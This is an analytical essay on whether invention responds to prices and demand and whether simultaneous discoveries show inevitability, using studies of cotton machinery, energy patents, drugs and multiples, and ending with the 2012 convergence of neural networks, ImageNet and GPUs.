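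The effect runs in both directions, so an improvement on either side can set off further rounds. It can also leave both sides waiting. Suppose a better chip costs its maker 5 to develop, and earns 8 if a matching method exists but only 1 if it doesn't. The method's developer has the same costs and earnings. Each gains 3 if both go ahead, but one that goes ahead alone loses 4. Each will therefore go ahead only if it thinks the other is more than 4/7 (about 57%) likely to do so. Both may do nothing even though both could profit, and that outcome is stable as long as neither expects the other to move.

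An unrelated market can break the deadlock. If the chip would also earn its maker 4 from customers who have no interest in the method, the maker loses nothing by going ahead, even if no method follows. Once the chip exists, the method's developer can count on a gain of 3, so the method is developed in response to a chip that was not built for it.

Even when both sides go ahead, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect them to do less research than would be best for the two together, and to do it later. Each side pays for all of its own research, but part of the benefit goes to the other. If they deal only through ordinary sales, neither takes the other's benefit into account. Progress slows further because each side has trouble forecasting what the other will develop.

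A single complement may also not be enough. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs but pays off only once enough of them exist. Output grows slowly or even falls while people develop them, then grows faster. To someone looking only at output, complements developed over many years would seem to have arrived together at the start of the boom.

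### Someone has to see that it would pay

All of these mechanisms require someone who can see that the missing input would be worth developing. In Acemoglu's account, inventors know what each kind of machine would earn. The engineers Rosenberg describes knew which part was holding up the rest, and he stressed that society at the time was capable of solving the problems. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, each side has to anticipate what the other will develop.

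Someone who sees an opportunity also needs the skill or money to act on it. Rosenberg suggested that this partly explains why bottlenecks prompted fewer inventions in farming than in manufacturing. Factories employed people who could solve the technical problems they met, whereas farmers with failing crops were seldom geneticists or soil chemists. Many farming problems went unsolved until there were agricultural colleges and specialised professions.

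A cheap input makes its complement more valuable, but this changes nobody's plans if nobody can see that the complement is worth developing. The complement then arrives at the same rate as it would have anyway, and an overhang builds up in the meantime. Two inputs can therefore be strong complements and still arrive independently, so evidence that they work well together doesn't show that one called forth the other.

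The laser is an example. Rosenberg recounts in a later paper, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, that the lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on it because they saw no relevance to telephones. Light could carry calls over long distances only through a sufficiently transparent material, and the glass fibres of 1960, when the first laser worked, lost almost all of the light within tens of metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that impurities caused most of the loss and that purer glass could carry telephone signals. A team at Corning, an American glassmaker, produced a suitable fibre in 1970. This was ten years after the first laser, but only four years after someone had publicly explained why the fibre would be worth making.

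A response lag therefore consists of the time it takes someone to notice the opportunity and the time it takes to build the complement. Suppose a complement arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year while nobody is looking for it and 0.5 a year once people are, and that someone notices the opportunity at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. The average wait is then 4.7 years, compared with two years if people notice immediately and ten if they never do. In one case out of three, the complement arrives before anyone has noticed the need for it, so some complements should arrive by chance even where inducement works well.

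People can also be wrong about what will be profitable. Rosenberg begins his later paper by observing that most attempts at innovation fail. In the 1980s, engineers built parallel computers for logic programming, which they expected to be important, and those computers were badly suited to neural networks.

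## How strongly and how fast has invention followed prices and demand?

In the 1960s the economist Jacob Schmookler argued that invention follows sales, which economists call the demand-pull view. He found, for example, that patents for railway equipment tended to follow purchases of it. The rival view, technology push, holds that the state of science and engineering determines which inventions are possible and when. In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg, the same Rosenberg who described focusing devices, criticized the demand-pull studies for treating almost any human need as demand. Every successful invention meets some need, so a researcher who looks back from successes will always find one. The need usually existed long before the invention, so it can't explain why the invention came when it did.

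A link between sales and patents does not by itself show that demand causes invention, because good inventions also create sales. Economists therefore look for changes in prices or markets that inventors did not cause, such as those that follow a war, an oil embargo or a shift in the ages of a population.

### How far did invention shift?

The American Civil War provides perhaps the cleanest case. Hanlon's 2014 manuscript *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, published in *Econometrica* in 2015, examines the war's effect on British cotton mills. In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The war began in April 1861 and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, so British spinners turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, more dirt and small seeds that clung tightly to the plant. Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems: gins,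 which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean compressed cotton; and carding machines, which take out the remaining dirt.

Hanlon counted British patents for these machines and for 19 other categories of preparation and spinning machinery from 1855 to 1876. The three categories made up about 4–6% of the patents before the war and more than 15% at times during it, with a peak in 1863. By 1867 they were back to 6%. His regression implies that wartime patenting in the three categories was about three times what would be expected from the other 19. To check whether this could be luck, he repeated the estimate for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none gave as large an effect. A much more conservative test, which allows for there being only three affected categories, gave a probability of about 4% for such a result by chance.

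Mills also wasted less cotton. Hanlon estimates that spinners lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868. The new machines probably explain much of the drop, but he also quotes an observer from 1886 who credited better handling of the crop in India.

The war also allowed a test of Acemoglu's result that, with an elasticity of substitution above 2, an input that becomes more abundant can end up relatively more expensive. Indian cotton became much cheaper relative to American cotton in early 1862. Its relative price then recovered and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their supplies were too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low. The evidence on the elasticity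 is poor. An earlier estimate was 1.96, while Hanlon's was above 5.5 but imprecise. The relative price of Indian cotton also began to recover in late 1862, before gin patents peaked, so the new gins can't have caused all of the recovery.

Energy prices provide a longer record. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises of the 1970s. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports the main estimate, an elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies, which means that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patents, as a share of all patents, by about 3.5%. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar effect in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. Industries produced 3.4% more green patents when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher.

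Estimates for medicines are far larger. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) used changes in the American population, which enlarge the market for some categories of drug and shrink it for others. A 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs in that category. This response is hard to take literally. If every new drug needed the same revenue to repay its research, a 1% larger market would support only about 1% more drugs. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since drug companies have little influence over how many people reach a given age.

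### More invention or different invention?

Most of these figures measure the direction of invention. The energy share of patents that Popp measured would rise if engineers left other fields to work on energy, even if the total number of inventions stayed the same. Ley and colleagues found that the 10% price rise increased the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8%, more than it increased green patents themselves. This implies that other patents fell slightly, which suggests that some inventors switched fields.

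Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, measured the rate and direction of innovation separately. They collected data on more than 1,400 models of room air conditioner, central air conditioner and gas water heater, mostly from Sears catalogues printed between 1958 and 1993. For each product, they estimated how production cost depended on capacity and energy use, and how that relationship changed over time. Overall progress lets manufacturers cut production cost and energy use in the same proportion, while a change of direction makes an extra unit of energy efficiency cheaper. Manufacturers can also start selling more efficient models that they already knew how to make, which requires no new technology.

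Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of progress in room air conditioners, central air conditioners or water heaters. They did affect the direction of progress in air conditioners, though the evidence is weaker for central ones. In 1975 a room air conditioner that used 10% less energy cost about 4% more to make, and a 10% rise in energy prices reduced that extra cost by roughly a tenth. Energy prices had no detectable effect on the direction of progress in water heaters.

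They then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. The room air conditioners on sale became about 30% more efficient between 1973 and 1993, and rising prices accounted for 28% of that gain. Rising prices also accounted for 27% of the 59% gain in central air conditioners, whose data end in 1988, and 46% of the 11% gain in water heaters. Government efficiency standards explained some of the rest, but 43% of the improvement in room air conditioners and 62% in central ones came from neither prices nor standards. Part of this may be a response to government-funded research or other influences that the study did not measure.

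A policy can reduce the number of inventions while steering them toward a different goal. American rules once required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Stations gained nothing by exceeding 90%, so inventors worked on making scrubbers cheaper to run. The 1990 Clean Air Act introduced tradable pollution permits, which rewarded stations for removing more. As Popp recounts, inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents than before, but the new knowledge created each year raised the share of sulphur dioxide removed by 1.71%. Someone counting only patents would have concluded that the new policy discouraged invention.

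### New ideas or ideas already on the shelf?

Invention that responds quickly may be new, or it may develop something people already knew how to do. In the cotton industry, wartime invention was mostly development for carding machines and a mixture of the two for gins. Many carding patents covered changes to parts of existing machines, and the textile engineers Dobson & Barlow received 53 wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. The firm seems to have made no gins before the war, and during it switched between four designs in four years. Hanlon describes many gin patents as entirely new machines, sometimes with new ways of ginning. But Dobson & Barlow's second design was called the Macarthy gin, after a roller gin that an American inventor had patented in 1840, more than twenty years before the war made the idea worth building in Britain.

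Solar power seems to have followed a similar course. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, an early draft of his energy study, Popp (1999) compared technologies that supply energy, such as solar panels, with technologies that save it. Patents for the supply technologies followed the current year's energy prices closely but did not rise with the previous year's. Popp's explanation is that engineers already knew how to build many of these devices, which had not been worth selling while energy was cheap, so they could take designs "off the shelf" and patent them. Industrial methods of saving energy were already in use, so improving them required new research. The draft's estimates differ from those he published, but the explanation doesn't depend on their exact size.

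The drug study has the best evidence that demand can lead to something new. In its published version, Acemoglu and Linn found that larger markets also attracted more new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient regulators had not approved before, so copies of old drugs don't count. But a new molecule may treat a disease in much the same way as earlier drugs, so counting new molecules doesn't show how many were breakthroughs.

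### How long did the responses take?

| Response | What set it off | Time taken | How new the ideas were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents for cleaning Indian cotton (Hanlon) | Civil War, from April 1861 | Rise in 1861, peak in 1863 | Altered parts in carding machines; many new gins |
| American solar patents (Popp) | Oil crisis, from October 1973 | From 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975 | Partly existing designs |
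| American energy patents in general (Popp) | Energy prices | About 31% of the effect in two years, 61% in five and 85% in ten | Mixed |
| Efficiency of appliances on sale (Newell and colleagues) | Energy prices | Effects spread over one to five years | Improved versions of familiar products |
| Green patents in 18 countries (Ley and colleagues) | Energy prices over the previous five years | Effect grows at longer lags | Not separated |
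| New drugs (Acemoglu and Linn) | Changes in the population | No single starting date | Includes new molecules |

Inventors usually began to respond within two years, and most of the measured response came within ten. The two fastest cases, cotton machinery and solar energy, had favourable conditions. Textile inventions made up more than 11% of British patents in those decades, so the industry already had experienced inventors looking for such work. By 1862 some people expected the American South to produce less cotton for years after the war, which made machines for Indian cotton a better investment. The solar count started at only ten patents, and some of the 1973 rise to 36 probably came before the oil embargo began that October.

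The percentages for energy patents in general come from a model in which inventors predict future prices from past ones, and each year counts 82.9% as much as the year after it. The lag in this model is the time inventors take to believe that a price change will last. Many inventors apply for patents early in their work, because patent law rewards whoever files first and filing costs little. A usable product can take longer. Appliance makers, for example, needed about one and a half to two years to redesign a single model, and three or more to bring out a new range.

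Some of the lag is the time buyers take to notice running costs. Before the United States required room air conditioners to carry labels showing their energy use, changes in electricity prices had almost no measurable effect on the efficiency of the models on sale. Afterwards the effect was strong. Water heaters also responded significantly only after labelling. But central air conditioners responded to prices before they carried labels, possibly because buyers compare more carefully when a purchase is large. Labels therefore seem to help where buyers would otherwise overlook running costs.

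Popp's estimate also gives a more realistic speed for the earlier model of three inputs. If complements arrived as quickly as energy patents responded, both remaining inputs would follow the first within two years about 10% of the time, not 40%. Inducement would then make it only about three times as likely as chance that all three arrive within two years, instead of twelve times. The comparison is rough because increasing patents in a field is much easier than producing one particular invention, and some complements never arrive.

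These studies are also poor at detecting very slow responses. Newell and colleagues, for example, allowed for price changes up to five years old, so they could not have linked a new design to a price rise twenty years earlier. Ley and colleagues found that the effect of energy prices grows with the lag, which suggests that short windows miss part of the effect. The gaps of 7 to 21 years between algorithms and datasets in the Edge essay are longer than any lag these studies measured, so they don't contradict the studies' findings.

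### Demand without the means to meet it

Strong demand sometimes brings little invention. Patents for most energy technologies jumped during the oil crises, but patents for fuel cells and for continuous casting, a way of making steel that saves energy and material, did not. In his 1999 draft, Popp suggests that inventors had used up the promising ideas in these fields during the 1960s, when patenting was heavy, and had little to build on until new discoveries were made. But other conditions also changed. Electricity companies built too many large power stations in the 1970s, which made small, modular fuel cells more attractive in the 1980s. A lack of new science is therefore a plausible but not conclusive explanation.

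He tested the idea more generally by measuring how useful earlier inventions were to later ones, using the probability that later patents would cite a patent from a given year. He adjusted this for the number of later patents and for changes in how often patents cite one another. In the draft, an average year's change in this measure altered energy patenting by about 6.8%, compared with 3.4% for an average year's change in prices. The measure also fell over time in most fields. The easiest ideas may have been used up, which would explain why patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s although energy prices kept rising until 1981.

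Popp's result for prices depends on this measure. When he replaced it with a simple time trend in the 2002 study, the estimated effect of higher energy prices on patenting became negative. He argues that the trend is a poor substitute because the supply of useful ideas rises as well as falls. His argument is reasonable, but the 3.5% figure is only as reliable as patent citations are as a measure of useful knowledge.

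How much a product improves when energy prices rise depends partly on how hard it is to improve. Between 1973 and 1993 the price of natural gas rose by 69% relative to manufacturing costs, and the price of electricity by 24%. Yet gas water heaters became only 11% more efficient, while room air conditioners, which run on electricity, became 30% more efficient. According to Newell and colleagues, a water heater that used 10% less energy cost about 40% more to make in 1975, ten times the extra cost for a room air conditioner.

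For centuries people would have paid a great deal for a cure for infections, but nobody could search for one systematically until scientists had worked out that microbes cause infections. Patent studies rarely capture such cases, because a field nobody knows how to enter produces no patents and seldom has its own category. Popp, for instance, dropped technologies without a clear patent classification. The studies therefore mostly cover fields where invention was already possible, and probably overstate how reliably demand produces it elsewhere.

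Later economists have largely accepted that both demand and technical opportunity matter. Prices and markets clearly change the direction of invention, since the effect appears in three very different industries where inventors did not control the source of the change. There is much less evidence that they raise the overall rate of invention, and the one study that measured the rate separately found no effect. Engineers who already know roughly what to build usually start within a year or two and do most of the work within ten. None of these studies shows how long invention takes when it first requires a new discovery. We can therefore expect cheaper hardware to bring quick improvements to known methods, but we cannot predict from these cases how long a new kind of method would take.

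## What does simultaneous invention show about whether a discovery would have come anyway?

Patent studies rarely capture discoveries that nobody yet knows how to make, but simultaneous discoveries offer another way to study them. If two people independently made the same discovery at about the same time, it would still have been made if either one of them had been absent.

### The argument for inevitability

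In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Such lists usually include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray disclosed on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas inferred that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on the talents of particular inventors. Critics attacked them for being vague about what counts as the same idea, as Michaël Bikard recounts in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

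The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, working with 264 multiples. He argued that singletons, the discoveries that only one person made, are the cases that need explaining. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

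One of Merton's arguments concerned Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. Merton also pointed to the trouble scientists take to publish first. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises this argument, their behaviour shows that singletons are really forestalled multiples, in which others were on the way to the same result and stopped when they heard the news.

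That explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A discovery with two discoverers supports it, and so does a discovery with one, since we can always suppose that rivals gave up. Testing it requires either a complete count of discoveries, including those with a single discoverer, or a case in which rivals didn't hear of the first discovery.

### What random picking would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in the 1960s that chance alone could explain the lists of simultaneous discoveries. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are waiting and that 1,000 scientists each pick one at random, without knowing the others' choices. The number of scientists who pick a given discovery approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 368 discoveries are picked by no one, 368 by one scientist, 184 by two, 61 by three, and 19 by four or more. More than a quarter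 of the discoveries are therefore picked by two or more scientists, even though all were equally likely to be picked.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, that the Poisson model predicted almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared chance, individual genius and the zeitgeist (the conditions of the time) as explanations. Chance had the most support, followed by the zeitgeist.

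The chance model also implies that many possible discoveries are never made. These don't appear in lists of multiples, but the model lets us estimate their share from the multiples that do. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3. If a list has a third as many triples as doubles, then μ = 1, and the share of discoveries that nobody makes is e⁻¹, or 37%. Simonton concluded from estimates of this kind that scientific progress is to a large extent indeterminate, using the same lists that Ogburn, Thomas and Merton had offered as evidence of inevitability.

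The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied in 1983 that scientists don't make discoveries independently of one another. Once somebody publishes a discovery, others hear of it and stop looking, which lowers the chance that anyone else will make it. If Brannigan and Wanner are right, the number of people who make a discovery depends partly on how slowly news travels. A multiple discovery from the seventeenth century, when letters took weeks, is then weaker evidence that it was ripe than one from the 1990s.

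### Some problems draw more seekers

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared the Poisson model with four collections of multiples: historical lists of 264 from Merton and 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified themselves among papers from 1900 to 2020. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than the model predicts. Li and colleagues granted that this long tail undermines Merton's mathematics but held that it supports his claim that discoveries are inevitable.

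Simonton's earlier success with the Poisson model doesn't necessarily conflict with this. In the example of 1,000 discoveries, doubles and triples make up 93% of all multiples. A curve that fits those will account for nearly all the variation in a list, even if it badly underpredicts the small number of discoveries with six or more discoverers.

The 624 cases are the weakest of the four collections. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that had displaced the earlier work they cited most, so that later authors cited the new paper and ignored the old one. They counted two papers as the same discovery if both had displaced the same predecessor. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who each reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof in the 1930s, made the same discovery by this test. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. Li and colleagues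 treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, although James Watson and Francis Crick had seen X-ray evidence from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their own model.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the measure of displacement can also hide real simultaneous discoveries. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If two papers jointly make earlier work obsolete and later authors cite both, each paper should score close to 1. But if one of the two cites the other, the citing paper's score can drop to −1, because the measure then treats its twin as part of the earlier literature. They built an alternative measure and examined the ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most. All ten belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, but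 some of these were a single result that one team published in two papers, which isn't independent discovery.

These problems don't affect the other three collections, so the long tail is probably real, but that doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. In the earlier example of 1,000 discoveries and 1,000 scientists, suppose that 100 fashionable problems attract an average of 5.5 scientists each, while the other 900 attract an average of only 0.5. The total effort is the same, but the results differ.

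| | Equal attention | Unequal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries with six or more discoverers | fewer than 1 | 47 |
| Discoveries that nobody makes | 368 | 546 |
| Chance that someone solves a fashionable problem | – | 99.6% |
| Chance that someone solves one of the others | – | 39% |

Unequal attention produces the long tail and leaves more discoveries unmade, because the fashionable problems become almost certain to be solved at the expense of the rest. Applying Price's model to the resulting list, using the ratio of triples to doubles, would give an estimate that 40% of discoveries go unmade, when the true figure is 55%. A long tail is therefore evidence that scientists crowd onto some problems. It supports inevitability only for those problems, and it makes the average discovery look less inevitable than Simonton's estimates did.

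### How common are multiples?

A list of examples can't show how often simultaneous invention occurs, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers left out. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that start from a whole population of work instead.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. 63% had been beaten to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. The two answers are roughly consistent, since a scientist who faces that risk on each project would have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once over about 39 projects.

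Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Researchers in this field deposit finished models in a shared database, usually in confidence until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing of each other's results. The table shows their figure beside others that Clancy collected.

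| Study | What counts as a multiple | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, 1966 | Someone else publishes the result of a scientist's project first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein, 1999–2017 | Two teams solve closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues, 2007–2011 | Several papers bring the same new term into evolutionary medicine in one year | 5.6% of lasting new terms |
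| Bikard, medical and biological papers | Later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side | Under 0.1% of papers |
| US patent disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | Two applicants claim the same invention | 0.02% of patents |

The range is wide mainly because the definitions differ. The 5.6% figure overestimates independent discovery because it includes authors who used their own new term in two papers. Bikard's figure is too low because his method recognises a pair only if both papers have several citations and enough of the papers that cite them are available in full. The patent figure comes from interferences, the proceedings in which the American patent office used to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. It counts only rivals whose claims overlapped closely enough to start a dispute, so it would miss any inventor who gave up after learning of a competitor.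 Clancy considers 2–3% plausible for academic research, though he regards it as the high end.

### Would someone else have found it later?

A multiple requires two people to make a discovery at nearly the same time. Whether a discovery would have come anyway is a question about the following decades. Clancy connects the two by imagining that a researcher drops a project that takes a year. If the chance that someone else would have published it that year was p, and the chance stays the same every year afterwards, then

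$$P(\text{nobody finds it within 20 years}) = (1-p)^{20}.$$

With p at 2%, a typical abandoned idea would have a 67% chance of remaining unfound for twenty years, and with p at 3%, a 54% chance. If the 2–3% risk is spread over a two-year project, the chance rises to 74–82%. The result for patents is similar. Clancy estimates from rejected applications that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within ten years, or 0.8% a year, which would leave 85% without a second inventor after twenty. He puts little weight on this estimate because some rejected applicants had copied the earlier patent and some would-be reinventors had found that patent and given up.

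The formula assumes that p never changes. But p could rise as a field fills in the surrounding knowledge, as Merton's account implies, or fall as the field moves on to other questions. Both seem to happen, so we need cases in which scientists were cut off from one another's results.

During the First World War, scientists on each side had trouble getting the other side's journals, and the share of their citations that went to enemy countries fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they became less alike in every year of the war. If existing knowledge had determined the next discoveries, two groups that started from the same literature should have kept working on similar topics. But title similarity is a crude measure. It shows that the two sides worked on different topics, but it doesn't show that either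 side missed something the other found.

During the Cold War, mathematicians in Moscow developed areas of probability and geometry that Americans had worked on much less, according to George Borjas and Kirk Doran. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Yet some important results appeared on both sides. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, recounts that in about 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both arrived at the theorem that founded the modern study of which problems are too hard for computers. Researchers in both countries were already working intensively on the scheduling and planning methods that led to it.

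The pattern fits Clancy's conclusion that p varies with how important an idea looks beforehand. The best evidence comes from Hill and Stein, who predicted a protein structure's citations using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams, and the busiest group of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Multiples also receive more citations later (26 over five years, against 17 for other structures), but this is weaker evidence because attention to a race could itself produce citations.

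If an idea that everyone can see is important has a 10% chance of being published by someone else each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 12%. Clancy therefore expects the main trunk of knowledge to be well backed up by other potential discoverers, but not most of its branches. An important discovery is more easily missed if its importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for it. The 10% figure is Clancy's illustration, and nobody has measured how many of history's major discoveries looked important in advance.

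### Parallel discovery in AI

Two studies have tried to count parallel discoveries in AI, with results that seem to conflict.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Huang used Kim and colleagues' method to give each paper a vector, a list of numbers that describes the later research descending from it. Two papers from the same year counted as a possible multiple if they had no author in common and almost the same vector. This gave 483,809 pairs. Only 162 remained after Huang required both papers to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers and to belong to an identifiable topic. The two papers shared a topic in just four of these pairs, which contain at most eight papers, about 0.02% of all submissions.

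In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) compared the development of neural networks with biological evolution. Animals have evolved eyes several times, and Spiro found 14 features of neural networks that were each invented three to five times by different groups. They include attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through.

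Most of the disagreement comes from what each study treats as one discovery. Huang compares individual papers from the same year, whereas Spiro's features are broad families whose members can be many years apart. His gating family includes gates from both recurrent language networks and the much newer state-space models. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, dates from 1997, and almost anyone designing a language model twenty years later would have known about it. When Spiro counted only inventions in different fields of application by teams with no authors in common, attention, gating and normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network) each still had four. But researchers in different fields go to the same conferences and read the same preprints, and Spiro treats his counts as upper bounds. He also catalogued only features with at least three inventions, so the number 14 can't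 show what share of AI's methods had several inventors.

Huang's method, by contrast, undercounts simultaneous discoveries. It covers one conference, so it misses any pair in which one team published elsewhere. It also leaves out about a third of the papers because they had no clear topic. If the second team's paper is rejected, it will probably get few citations, and the three-citation rule then removes the pair. The result also depends on the filters. In a separate check, Huang looked for pairs that later papers often cited together although neither paper cited the other. About 0.2% of the original 483,809 pairs, or roughly 970, met this test.

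Huang suggests that preprints make parallel discoveries rare in AI. A team that sees a rival's preprint can cite it within weeks and present its own work as a comparison or an extension. Two independent efforts then look as if one built on the other. This is plausible, but Huang did not test it against a similar field without preprints. If it is right, a low count of multiples in AI reflects fast communication, not a lack of rivals. This would be an extreme form of the effect that Brannigan and Wanner proposed.

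Such counts can miss cases of independent invention. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper on what they called the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. The following month Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted essentially the same method. Kingma and Welling later cited the DeepMind paper and described it as independent work. The two papers fell outside the period of Huang's study, but the citation would have excluded them anyway, because Huang's check requires that neither paper cite the other.

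Several people discovered backpropagation, and the number depends on how it is defined. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in 1970 to trace rounding errors through a long calculation, not to train networks. Paul Werbos reached it in a 1974 thesis on prediction in the social sciences. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version for neural networks in 1985, a year before the paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it popular. People found the mathematical procedure repeatedly over more than fifteen years in unrelated fields, while three groups published its use for training networks with several layers within about two years. Under either definition, backpropagation would probably have arrived by the late 1980s even if any one of these people had not worked on it.

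In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published reasoning models within days of each other. Both had trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer to a problem was correct, and both had found that they could leave out more elaborate techniques such as searching through trees of partial solutions. The teams appear to have worked separately, but OpenAI had already announced a model called o1 in September 2024 and disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught it to work through long chains of reasoning. Although OpenAI published few details, other labs then knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look.

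Whitty describes similar cases in mathematics, in which one "unlocking idea" prompts several proofs. After a breakthrough in 2005 on the gaps between prime numbers, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made major advances in 2013. Three independent proofs of another theorem appeared around 2003, and all relied on a long paper from 1987. In such cases, the later discoverers work independently of one another but all depend on the unlocking idea. Their agreement shows that the last step was within reach of many people, but not whether the unlocking idea would have come without the people who produced it.

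Whitty also suggests that multiples are less likely when a result needs machinery so large and difficult that only a small group can use it, and the group's members usually coordinate their work. Training the largest AI models may be similar, because few organisations can afford it. With fewer rivals, there would be fewer others to make a discovery if one company missed it, though AI companies compete and don't coordinate as Whitty's mathematicians do.

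### Secure lines can still be far apart

A robust line of research need not be synchronised with the others. Suppose five teams are looking for a method and each has a 10% chance a year of finding it. On average, the method then arrives about two years after they start, instead of ten with a single team. But we can't tell from the number of teams whether the people building the matching dataset started in the same decade.

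Several people independently making the same advance in methods, data or hardware may not affect when a capability becomes possible. If nobody had found backpropagation until 1986, large networks would not have come any later, because suitable chips were still about two decades away.

The dates of a simultaneous discovery can sometimes show how other lines of research affected it. Whitty describes a theorem about groups of permutations that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870, which mathematicians had overlooked. The theorem became useful when a huge joint project to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of other finite groups, was nearing completion, because it let mathematicians apply the classification to new problems. The mathematician Peter Cameron thinks the most likely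 explanation for the long neglect is that nobody had much use for the theorem before then. Two people found it soon after the classification made it valuable, though apparently nobody had looked for it in the previous century.

Inducement predicts this pattern, and the evidence for it is the timing. Two discoverers alone would have meant only that the theorem was within reach, which Jordan had already shown. Backpropagation was discovered more than once, but long before there were chips that suited it, so those chips can't have drawn people to it. Combinations of inputs can also be discovered more than once. Several teams had trained neural networks on graphics chips before 2012, though that alone doesn't show that any of them was about to add a dataset as large as ImageNet.

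## Was the 2012 meeting of neural networks, ImageNet and GPUs luck?

In the autumn of 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest for programs that name the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had built it using a method from the 1980s, a dataset published in 2009 and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw the pictures in video games. Many accounts date the current AI boom from that win. The people who developed the method, the dataset and the chips mostly had separate aims, so luck seems a plausible explanation for the combination.

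### Three lines with separate motives

Neural networks are the oldest of the three. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun worked with Hinton for a year and then moved to Bell Laboratories, where he used backpropagation to train convolutional networks that read handwriting. Understanding AI reports that at one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But such networks did badly on larger, more complex images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Hinton, LeCun and a few others stayed with neural networks because they expected them to outperform the alternatives eventually.

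AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks but was far larger, with 60 million adjustable weights compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. It also used some recent refinements, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

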